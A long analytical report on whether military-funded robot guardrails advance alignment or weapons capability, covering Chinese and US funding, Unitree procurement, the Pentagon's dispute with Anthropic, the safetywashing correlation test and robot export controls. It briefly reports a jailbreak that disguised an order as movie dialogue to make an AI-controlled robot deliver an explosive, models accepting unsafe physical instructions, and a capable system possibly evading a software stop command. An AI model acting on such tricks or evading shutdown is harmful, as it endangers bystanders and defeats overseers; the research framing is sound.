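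The guardrail experiments test whether a system can detect hazards such as a fork in a microwave, but they do not test some of the hardest judgments in combat, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognize surrender, because it can depend on context, conduct and intent.

### The humanoid standards committee

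In November 2025 MIIT, the ministry that supervises the Seven Sons, announced a 65-member committee to develop national standards for humanoid robots. The ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee. The five vice chairs include the founders of Unitree and AgiBot, two of China's leading robot makers, and the heads of state-backed humanoid centers in Shanghai and Beijing.

In *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, Cheung (2025) identifies three committee members from the Seven Sons, one each from Beihang, Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. A fourth member works at the 43rd Research Institute of CETC, the arms company that owns CAEIT, and a fifth at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which has helped an aircraft institute design military drones. These five make up about 8 percent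 of the committee. Cheung also counts a member from a disaster-prevention institute as a sign of military interest, reasoning that robots able to clear rubble could help the PLA fight in cities.

Cheung concludes that the committee will make humanoids "dual-use by design", with features such as secure communications and resistance to electromagnetic interference. The membership list proves institutional contact, but it does not establish this conclusion. A robotics professor from Beihang may be there for expertise in joints and motors, and hospitals want secure communications too. Draft standards would be much better evidence. A requirement to keep working under deliberate jamming would support Cheung's reading, but a requirement for an emergency stop button would not, because one is useful in almost any setting.

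The committee could still affect how safety methods spread because, according to Cheung, standards in China help decide which products can win public contracts. If the committee made a guardrail compulsory, manufacturers would have to adopt it whether they sold to nursing homes or to the PLA. Cheung reports no such requirement.

### Who buys Unitree's robots

In July 2025, Kharon published an examination of procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 on purchases from Unitree, whose founder, Wang Xingxing, is one of the vice chairs. At least eight of the universities that had bought Unitree's products held government or military licenses for classified defense research and manufacturing, and at least five of the universities were on American or Canadian control lists. The customers included two of the Seven Sons, Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

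In December 2022, North University of China, which does weapons research for the PLA, recorded that it wanted its Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology". The purchase stands out because the buyer stated a military purpose, but the record does not show what, if anything, the university built.

The largest order Kharon describes is more ambiguous. In March 2025, Tongji University in Shanghai agreed to pay 8.26 million yuan (about $1.14 million) for ten humanoids and accessories, including depth cameras and laser scanners. A staff member said they were for training students, according to TechNode's *Tongji University purchases 10 Unitree humanoid robots for student training* (2025). Kharon points out that Tongji has bid for PLA contracts, but those bids don't rule out the training explanation. WireScreen's *Humanoid Robotics Intelligence*, a commercial briefing, records a September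 2023 sale of laser scanners, not robots, to Beihang's unmanned systems institute.

These sales are less striking next to Unitree's total output. The company sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Research and education customers provided 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to the company prospectus cited in Sun's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (2026). So many Chinese universities hold secrecy credentials that a company with this many academic customers would probably sell to some of those universities even if it had no plan to supply the PLA.

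American universities buy the same machines. Unitree's main North American distributor has had more than 150 universities as customers, and Harvard and MIT have bought robots through it, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). MIT also runs Lincoln Laboratory, but a sale to MIT is very weak evidence that Unitree supplies the Pentagon.

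Unitree denies selling to the Chinese military. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in a pledge not to weaponize their robots or help others do so. According to Sun, it stated in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. The company did not answer Kharon's questions. Rules that Beijing introduced in March 2025 limit what anyone may publish about the military, so Unitree's silence is not good evidence of whether it sells to the military.

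The PLA has certainly used the robots. In April 2025, it released a video of a Unitree robot dog, with the model's logo visible, firing a rifle from its back. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer Unitree model appeared in joint drills in Mongolia in 2026. It is still unclear how the PLA got the robot dogs in its exercises. They may have come through universities, or a buyer could have ordered them from a shop.

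Kharon investigated in 2026 whether Unitree was linked to the Robot Wolf. The wolf's maker, Wuba Intelligent Technology, is a subsidiary of an institute within China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms company. In February 2026, Wuba signed a cooperation agreement with Baweitong, a transport data company. A month later, Baweitong and Unitree released a robot dog for firefighters. Sharing a business partner is a much weaker link than a sale, and it does not show that the Robot Wolf contains any Unitree technology. The Pentagon nevertheless put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, Stan (2026) reported that June in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*.

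Sun thinks that looking for a contract is the wrong approach because state honors, tax breaks, university sales and seats on standards committees draw successful companies into military work without any order or consent. This would explain how Unitree's pledge and the rifle video can both be genuine. But the argument applies to almost any successful Chinese company in a strategic industry, so it cannot be used to identify which of them the PLA relies on. Contract data suggest that older suppliers still dominate. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 11 of the top 15 organizations in its ranking for AI-related PLA contracts were state-owned enterprises or defense-affiliated research institutions.

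The US Marines also tested a Unitree robot armed with a rocket launcher in November 2023, according to Kharon, which does not report how they obtained the robot. The test was not a program to equip units with the robots. It makes Unitree's explanation more plausible, because the Marines presumably did not need the company's help to attach the weapon.

### American research in Chinese robot dogs

The clearest transfer of technology runs from the American military to China. *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based the designs of its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programs. Its sources were a former US defense technology official and three researchers from the project. One of them, Gavin Kenneally, formerly of the University of Pennsylvania, described the outcome as "basically,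 the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale".

Researchers are well placed to recognize their own ideas, though they may also overrate their influence. They describe a better way to make a robot walk, which is a gain in capability, not a safety method. The case also shows that a military funder may have little control over how its research is used, since Unitree robots later appeared in PLA exercises.

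A safety method could spread in the same way, and probably faster, because software is easier to copy than a robot leg. There is a documented case with RoboGuard, which also received Army Research Laboratory funding and which the Hong Kong and Beijing team ran in its comparison of six guardrails. But that team was made up of academics who wanted to measure how well it worked.

### From a published method to a fielded weapon

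No public document seems to show that a weapon in service, in China or the West, uses a published safety method for AI-driven robots. The nearest Western case is the F-16's automatic recovery software, but it is a conventional program that backs up a human pilot. Newer methods have got as far as test vehicles. For example, DARPA says the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center led one of the evaluation teams in its Assured Autonomy program.

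On the Chinese side, none of the documents shows that RoboSafe has been installed on a Unitree robot or obtained by the PLA. The links are only indirect. Beihang researchers developed RoboSafe, a Beihang colleague sits on the standards committee with Unitree's founder, and the PLA has put rifles on Unitree's robots.

The table gives the most that each item proves and the kind of document that would prove more.

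| Evidence | What it proves | What would prove more |
|---|---|---|
| SAFRON call | Stated intent to fund assurance | A list of recipients and their results |
| RoboGuard's funding credit | Military money for a safety method | A military test report on RoboGuard |
| NUDT and *PLA Daily* articles | Stated intent of individual authors | An approved military requirement |
| Standards committee list | Institutional contact | Draft standards or minutes |
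| PLA tenders for humanoids | Stated intent to buy | Contract awards and specifications |
| Unitree's university sales | Sale of hardware | Reports on what the buyers built |
| Origins of Unitree's robot dogs | Transfer of a robot design | For a safety method, matching code in a military robot |

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that armies are not using these methods. Details of China's newest weapons are a state secret, according to another Reuters report, and a patent does not show that anyone has built the product. Guardrails are also harder to observe than robots, because a propaganda video can show the logo on a robot dog but not the software that decides whether the robot may fire.

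The American system is more open about who pays for research. DARPA published SAFRON's question, terms and budget, and the RoboGuard paper names the program. Brachfeld reports that University of Maryland researchers developing robot foundation models with DARPA money expect to publish their results and open-source their software. The RoboSafe paper, by contrast, lists no funders, and NUDT did not reply to Reuters. American disclosure is also incomplete, since DARPA's page does not name the other recipients of SAFRON awards, if there were any, and the Pentagon and the US Army did not comment for Baptista's article.

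Being open about funding is different from being open about purpose. NUDT's plan for clearing a building is far more explicit about combat than the SAFRON call, so comparing only these two documents would make Chinese robot research seem more warlike. A fairer comparison is with the contest for "militarized humanoid capabilities" that the US Army launched in 2025. It offered as much as $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, and the intended roles included offensive missions in cities.

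## Does safer mean aligned, or more capable?

DARPA and China's armed forces both want robots that do what their operators intend. Experiments can't fully settle whether a method that produces such robots also advances alignment, because that is partly a question about values. Some people stress that reliable machines win wars, and others that accidents harm both sides. Others object that an obedient machine can still do wrong, while some engineers expect methods for controlling robots to help control far more general AI. More than one of these views can be right, since the same safety filter could make a drone deadlier and help engineers learn how to keep a learned system within limits.

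### Reliability as a weapon

Suppose a commander wants at least a 95 percent chance that at least one drone reaches its destination. If each drone has a 60 percent chance of getting there and they fail independently, the commander must send four. If each has a 90 percent chance, two are enough. Research that made this improvement would halve the number of drones needed, whether or not the researchers had considered military use.

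DARPA's SAFRON call and Cheung's account of China's humanoid standards committee both reflect this view. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) record a civilian version, which holds that driverless cars are rare because they are not robust enough, so research on robustness is research on capability. They distrust such arguments when no measurements support them.

The argument holds for reliability but not for everything called safety. RoboSafe, for example, stopped most of the safe tasks in the Hong Kong comparison. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports a similar problem in two case studies of vision-language models that control how hard a robot pushes or pulls. Safeguards reduced helpful contact with people's bodies as well as harmful contact. An army medic's robot with such safeguards might refuse to press on a wound.

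The argument also applies too broadly. Armies need dependable tires, batteries and radios, but few people would call a tire laboratory a weapons laboratory. A useful version would need evidence of how much a particular method improves a weapon compared with how much it improves a hospital robot.

### Accidents that harm both sides

The American defense scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have argued that rival states share an interest in preventing accidents with military AI, since a malfunction could start or widen a war that neither wants. For example, a patrol drone with a navigation fault might cross a border, and the government on the other side might mistake this for an attack. A filter that kept the drone on its own side of the border would benefit both countries, much as devices that prevent accidental nuclear detonations do.

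Other accidents, such as a drone crashing on its own runway, harm only the owner, and a rival may welcome them. Armies may also use weapons more when they become safer, which could increase the total number of accidents. For example, an army that flies a thousand drone missions a year, with two accidents per thousand missions, has two accidents a year. If engineers halve the accident rate and the army then flies three thousand missions a year, it has three accidents a year.

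Ren and colleagues add that more capable AI systems cause fewer random accidents but can do more harm when used maliciously, so a fall in accidents does not show that total danger has fallen. The case for a shared benefit is therefore strongest for methods that confine a weapon to an area or let a person stop it, and weakest for methods that help it find its target. None of the guardrail experiments or flight tests measured the risk of escalation, so this argument remains conceptual.

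### Obedience and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Ren and colleagues define alignment as how well an AI system follows its operators' goals. By this definition, an armed robot that attacks exactly the people its commander names is perfectly aligned. Ren and colleagues treat "machine ethics", meaning whether a system behaves in morally acceptable ways, as a separate subject with its own tests. Others use "alignment" to include both, and some of them want a system to decline certain orders even from its own government.

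A disagreement of this kind reached the American courts in 2026, though it concerned Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, rather than a robot. The Pentagon had used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably. He also wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors would never have a veto over the department, and then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

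A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could do either. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the disputed limits existed only in the contract. In August 2026 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

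A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the one such case that the California order describes, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. While the petition was pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

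Anthropic and the Pentagon both asked for reliability. Anthropic meant that a weapon should not kill the wrong people, while the Pentagon meant that its software should not refuse a task, and a model could meet either demand without meeting the other.

The best reply to Amodei's position is that the government, not a developer, has the right to decide. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that judges in the majority wrote that balancing the risks is a job for the President and the Secretary of War. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. This is a serious objection to letting a developer set military policy, but it does not make obedience the same as alignment in the wider sense. If following the lawful chain of command were enough, a Chinese combat robot that obeyed the Central Military Commission would be as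 well aligned as an American one that obeyed the President, and few people in either country would accept that about the other's robots.

### From robots to more general AI

Many engineers care more about whether anyone can keep a learned system within limits than about who gives the orders. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that chatbot developers should borrow from robotics. They usually try to make the model itself safe through training, which improves its average behavior but does not protect against unfamiliar conditions or hostile prompts. Roboticists rarely assume that a learned controller will always behave safely, so they add layers such as filters and guardrails. Chatbot systems already have several layers, such as programs that classify requests or carry out actions, but no theory explains how the layers' guarantees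 combine.

If these methods carry over, it matters little who paid for them, because Air Force funding does not make a theorem less true. Civilian funding is also available. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper that presents robot foundation models as a subject for alignment and interpretability research, accompanied the launch of a program that received a seed grant from BlueDot Impact.

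The methods with the firmest guarantees only work with limits that someone can write down exactly. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a safety layer that works with any robot foundation model if engineers can express each constraint as a smooth function, much as they do for a barrier filter. The layer can't enforce a rule such as "do not deceive the user", because nobody knows how to write that rule as a smooth function.

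*Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* distinguishes action safety from decision safety. Action safety means avoiding collisions and excessive force, and existing methods handle it well, mostly regardless of which model controls the robot. Decision safety means choosing the right action in context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, and it became a problem only with foundation models. The filters on the X-62A belong to action safety, so studying them may reveal less about controlling general AI than their mathematical rigor suggests.

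Some recent work tries to combine the two. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model writes safety rules for the scene it observes, and a filter enforces them. The researchers compared this system, CORE, with a filter that only avoids obstacles and with a version that used rules a language model wrote before the robot set out. CORE's guarantee is probabilistic and allows for perception errors, but presumably it still depends on the model writing the right rules, as RoboGuard's does.

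Funding may also affect which limits researchers study. An air force has more reason to fund a precise definition of an altitude floor than a definition of surrender that would let a robot refuse to fire.

### Why aligning the model is not enough for a robot

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026, argues that robots need more than an aligned model. It calls for layers of guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-driven robots into dangerous actions. The first two authors had also led the work on RoboGuard, so they were recommending the kind of system they build.

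Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) explains that a robot must judge its surroundings as well as refuse harmful requests, since the same movement that pours hot water into a mug can pour it onto someone's hand. Developers have taught chatbots to refuse requests that are nearly always harmful, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but even these refusals can fail on a robot. In one experiment, researchers disguised an order as movie dialogue and got an AI-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device.

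Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* draws the contrast too sharply when it describes chatbot safety as absolute and robot safety as dependent on context. Chatbots need context too, since a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone in despair. But a robot has to work out its context from camera images that change every second, and it can't undo physical mistakes such as spilling boiling water.

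The *Science Robotics* paper proposes three defenses: written rules ("constitutions") in the model's standing instructions, checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training data that shows when actions are safe. The rules and training data act on the model, so most AI safety researchers would count them as alignment methods. Only the checks go beyond alignment. The argument establishes that alignment for conversation is not enough, but it leaves open how much could be achieved with better alignment for physical action.

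Recent measurements support that narrower claim. *Inspect Robots* (2026) connected six leading models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, to a two-armed robot and tested each on four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Each model received each instruction 20 times. For most of the instructions, no model refused more than once in 20 attempts, even though some of the tasks could have started a fire.

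The funding of the *Science Robotics* paper also shows that funding sources are a poor guide to whether research serves alignment or military capability. According to Penn Engineering, the team wants robots to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. No armed robot could obey that rule, yet DARPA's SAFRON program and a US Army research alliance helped pay for the work, along with the National Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety research.

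### The safetywashing test

A developer can make a model larger and then advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing". To detect it, they check whether a safety benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) ranks models in nearly the same order as general capability does.

They first arranged the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted more because of its units. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum of the columns that best captured the differences between models. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is:

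Capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the study, this single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation across 12 benchmarks. The team then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. This measure uses only the models' ranks. Without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in capability and 1, 2, 4 and 3 in safety. The differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1 (ignoring signs), so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 percent. This safety ranking could mostly reflect capability.

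For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The team called correlations below 40 percent low and reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
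| MT-Bench | People or AI judges would prefer its answers | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to bypass its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The results for ETHICS and sycophancy suggest that a model can learn to recognize right and wrong without becoming more inclined to act on it. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, not that the benchmark is good.

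How a safety property is measured can matter as much as which property is studied. Suppose one model is right half the time and reports 50 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated because their confidence matches their accuracy. Yet the Brier score, a common measure of error in which lower is better, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. On language models, this score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration alone. Engineers who test whether a robot can predict its own failures could likewise mistake better performance for better calibration.

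For defense-affiliated research, the test's main limitation is that it separates safety from general capability but not from military capability. An army wants models that resist jailbreaks and vision models that resist images an attacker has subtly altered, yet both kinds of resistance qualify as distinct safety properties under the test. Resistance to altered images has a correlation of −41.8 percent with general capability.

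### What later studies found

The 2024 results came from models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are now far behind the best. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applied a similar test to benchmarks for AI agents. Among models from the same organization, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for a measure of misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. Models from different organizations with similar scores on knowledge tests also differed in safety, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter a lot. The estimates are still rough, and even after adding more models, the researchers could not rule out an overall correlation of −0.44 for misalignment.

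*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also found that safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than a general gain in capability would have. Developers therefore don't have to wait for smarter models to make agents safer.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks with the same label did not. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept such as fairness may have several unrelated parts. Still, a buyer who sees a good score on one "robustness" test can infer little about how the model would score on another.

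### Applying the test to robots

Engineers could run many models on one robot, derive a capability score from ordinary tasks and check whether the safety ranking follows it. Testing 26 models on 12 ordinary tasks and four dangerous ones, with 20 attempts at each, would take 8,320 runs. At five minutes per run, one robot would need about 29 days of nonstop operation. This is slow but possible, and *Inspect Robots* has made the preparation easier. Each of its two small benchmarks took less than two days to set up and run with a first model.

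Its results are not yet enough for the test. Only four models took both the capability and the safety tasks, and two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly by chance one time in 24. If nearly every model accepts nearly every dangerous instruction, the models also differ too little in safety to rank reliably.

A robot can also seem safe because it is incompetent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might score worse on safety than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot help anyone design a weapon. Likewise, a robot may avoid stabbing anyone only because it can't hold a knife. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) addresses this by recording the robot planner's task success and safety separately. Planners often broke safety rules while succeeding, and those that succeeded more often were not correspondingly safer. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots,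 had a higher safety rate than the general models, but one model is weak evidence that specialization helps.

A simpler way to evaluate a guardrail or filter is to test the same robot and planner with and without it, as the Hong Kong team did. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, so the rules of a robot benchmark should require a constant model.

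### Five techniques compared

A technique can advance alignment, military capability or both, depending on what it does and who controls it. The table shows which of these five common techniques usually advance, though a particular design may differ.

| Technique | Whose intentions does it serve? | Does it raise mission performance? | Can the operator switch it off? | Does it carry over to more general systems? |
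|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful orders | Those of whoever set the rules, sometimes against the operator | Rarely | Not easily if it is trained into the model; easily if it is a separate program | Yes, since it came from chatbots |
| Safety filters | Those of whoever defined the safe region | Yes, if crashes are the main danger | Usually | Only where someone can define the limits exactly |
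| Resistance to sensor tampering | Mainly the operator's | Yes, especially against an enemy | Often, but there is little reason to | Partly |
| Failure detection | The operator's, and bystanders' if the robot then stops safely | Usually | Yes, by ignoring the warnings | Yes, probably widely |
| Human override | Those of whoever holds the switch | Mixed, because it prevents disasters but takes time and attention | Yes, by disconnecting it or not using it | In principle |

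Refusal is the technique most likely to protect people from the operator, and it was also a source of the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. If developers train refusal into the model, as Anthropic does, a buyer cannot remove it without retraining the model or choosing another. A separate program such as RoboGuard is easier to inspect and correct, but the buyer can replace its rules, so it gives bystanders less protection from an operator who means harm.

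Resistance to sensor tampering has the clearest military value and the least to do with whose goals a robot pursues. Some methods for achieving it, such as training a vision model on altered images, could protect other AI systems that process images, but a code that authenticates satellite signals would not help a chatbot.

Failure detection is the strongest candidate for serving both purposes. A system that notices when conditions are too unfamiliar and asks for help would be useful in a tank, an ambulance or a general AI assistant. Failure detection is also hard to compare across models. Ren and colleagues left out the related field of anomaly detection because it had no well-established benchmarks. How the system should respond to a warning is a separate choice, and an army may prefer that a damaged drone continue its attack.

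A human override protects people only if it works and the person controlling it uses it responsibly. The pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any moment, which made the tests safer for everyone nearby. But jamming may cut a ground robot's radio link, and a much more capable system might learn to work around a stop command enforced only by software. Even an override that always works protects civilians only from the machine's mistakes. If the officer who controls it has ordered an unlawful attack, the robot will carry out the attack unless something else in its design makes it refuse.

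## Export controls on robots, software and know-how

Export officials consider the item, who would receive it and how the recipient would use it. They don't have to decide whether a guardrail advances alignment or military capability. Neither the United States nor China has a general exemption for safety research, so a robotics team that wants to share its work abroad must check whether the item is on a control list, whether the recipient is on a list of restricted parties, and whether the work falls outside the rules because it is published or is basic research.

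### How controls reach a laboratory

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. Weapons come under stricter State Department rules, which would probably also cover a guardrail written specially for an armed robot.

The robot entry on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods covers only machines designed for places where munitions might explode, hardened against radiation or able to work above 30,000 meters. An ordinary robot dog is not on the list, although its thermal camera or navigation sensor may be. Unlisted goods are still "subject to" the export regulations if they are American-made or located in the United States. A company can usually ship them to China without a license, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

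The list also includes software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use an item. This information can leave the country in an email, a phone call or a conversation about a drawing.

If a professor in Pittsburgh shows a Chinese doctoral student unpublished technology that would need a license for export to China, US regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code, but not the use of a finished program or a robot. The regulations use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone born in Beijing who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A student with an American green card does not count as foreign. Because most robot guardrails are not on the control list, deemed exports are more likely to involve a laboratory's advanced sensors than its safety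 software.

China's 2020 Export Control Law contains a similar rule, though it doesn't use the same term. The law covers Chinese citizens and organizations that provide controlled items to foreigners, wherever they do so, and "items" include services and technical data. A Beijing engineer who explains a controlled technology to an American visitor could therefore need a license.

Export controls can also cover the AI models that a guardrail runs on. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen government center. The bulletin's July 6 issue reported that the department had withdrawn an export control order on Anthropic's core models. RoboSafe, the Beihang team's guardrail, used Google's Gemini for its reasoning. If a similar order covered Gemini, the team would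 keep its own code but lose access to the model that writes the safety tests.

### Fundamental research and the Entity List

American universities can share most of their robotics research because US export regulations exclude fundamental research. The regulations define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that result from such research are not subject to the regulations if the team intends to publish them. The exclusion applies regardless of the subject or how useful the results would be to an army.

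A guardrail can qualify for the exclusion whoever pays for it, including DARPA. But if the contract lets the funder forbid publication, the results are no longer "intended to be published" until the restriction ends. A company may review a draft to remove its own trade secrets or protect a patent, but it cannot have a general veto over publication.

The fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover physical objects, so a robot remains subject to the rules even if a university built it for an open project. It also doesn't cover most of the information used in the research. If a manufacturer lends a laboratory confidential drawings of a robot's joints to help it write a safety filter, the laboratory can publish the filter but can't pass on the drawings under the exclusion.

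These limits matter most when the other party is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports require a license. Beihang has been on it since 2001. For most Chinese universities, only listed technology and goods need a license, but for Beihang, everything subject to the regulations does, even an ordinary laptop. The department has also become stricter about licenses for China, according to its 2025 annual report, as summarized in the Shenzhen center's August 24 bulletin.

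The Entity List does not prohibit writing a paper with a Beihang professor, because published work and fundamental research are not subject to the export regulations. The listing restricts only what is sent to Beihang, so an American laboratory may download RoboSafe's code once the team releases it, but would need a license to send Beihang a robot for testing the next version.

### China's Announcement No. 63

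China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63 on November 30, 2026 (商务部, 2026). From December 29, exporters will need a license for certain legged robots and related parts, software and technology. A robot is covered if it meets any one of the thresholds in the table.

| Feature | Legged robots | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more with battery at rated load, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
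| Temperature for stable operation | 55°C or higher, or −30°C or lower | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A small robot dog that walks at 10 km/h and climbs ordinary stairs, with steps less than 20 centimeters high, would probably stay below these limits. One built for mountain rescue would probably exceed them, because it has to work in severe cold and climb over rocks.

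Some of the limits are hard to interpret. The Chinese word for a radio set, *diantai*, usually suggests a dedicated transceiver, but if it included Wi-Fi, nearly every robot dog would need a license. "Maximum speed" could mean the speed the motors can reach or the speed the installed software allows. If a safety filter kept a robot dog capable of 25 km/h to 15 km/h, the manufacturer might argue that it was below the limit, and officials might reply that the buyer could remove the filter.

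The hardware rule does not cover one- and two-legged robots unless they can be combined into a robot that it does cover. Most finished humanoids can therefore be exported freely. *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes this to their limited military potential. That is a reasonable description of humanoids today, though Chinese military researchers have proposed combat roles for them. Beijing may also want to protect a growing export industry, but it has not given this as a reason.

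The rules for software are much broader. They cover four kinds of system "specially designed" for legged robots:

- robot operating systems
- virtual simulators
- platforms that link robots to remote computers
- systems that collect data and train models

The technology rules cover ten kinds of know-how, including dexterous hands, combining data from several sensors, decisions about tasks, interaction with people, navigation and coordinating groups of robots. These rules have no performance thresholds and, as Stan (2026) points out in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, apply to legged robots of every type. A company could therefore export a humanoid without a license but need one to sell the system that trained it. The announcement does not explain how the rules apply to an operating system already installed on an exempt humanoid.

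Joints need a license only if the manufacturer designed them for a controlled robot and they exceed both 200 newton-meters of torque and 100 newton-meters per kilogram.

Of the ten kinds of controlled know-how, only "motion and operation control" technology is exempt when it is for basic research. A controller that keeps a robot dog from walking off a ledge would most naturally count as motion control, so researchers could share it if their work is basic research. A guardrail such as RoboSafe, which checks whether the robot should carry out a task, is closer to "task decision" technology, which has no exemption. The guardrail is less likely than the controller to improve a military robot's agility, so the exemption does not follow military risk very closely.

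Exporters must also declare robots that are not subject to export controls but come close to a control limit, and list their specifications. Customs can hold a shipment while it checks a doubtful declaration.

### Beijing's reasons

A ministry spokesperson told reporters that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The spokesperson presented the controls as normal international practice, promised to approve applications that meet the rules, and said China had told some foreign governments in advance. Bomb disposal mostly protects people, but the same robot could also place a bomb.

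*部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制* (万, 2026) interviewed Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. Gao argued that four-legged robots cross rough ground better than wheeled or tracked ones and could carry guns or explosives, and that large numbers of cheap robots could carry out complex attacks. He said the thresholds were meant to cover high-performance machines, not ordinary ones, so officials are unlikely to treat Wi-Fi as a radio set. He also said the software rules target software above a certain level of capability, but the announcement sets no such level.

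In the interview, Gao, a researcher at a defense-affiliated university, described robot dogs as potential weapons platforms. The interview is weak evidence of how officials will decide individual cases, because Gao is not a ministry official and the interview appeared on a state broadcaster's website.

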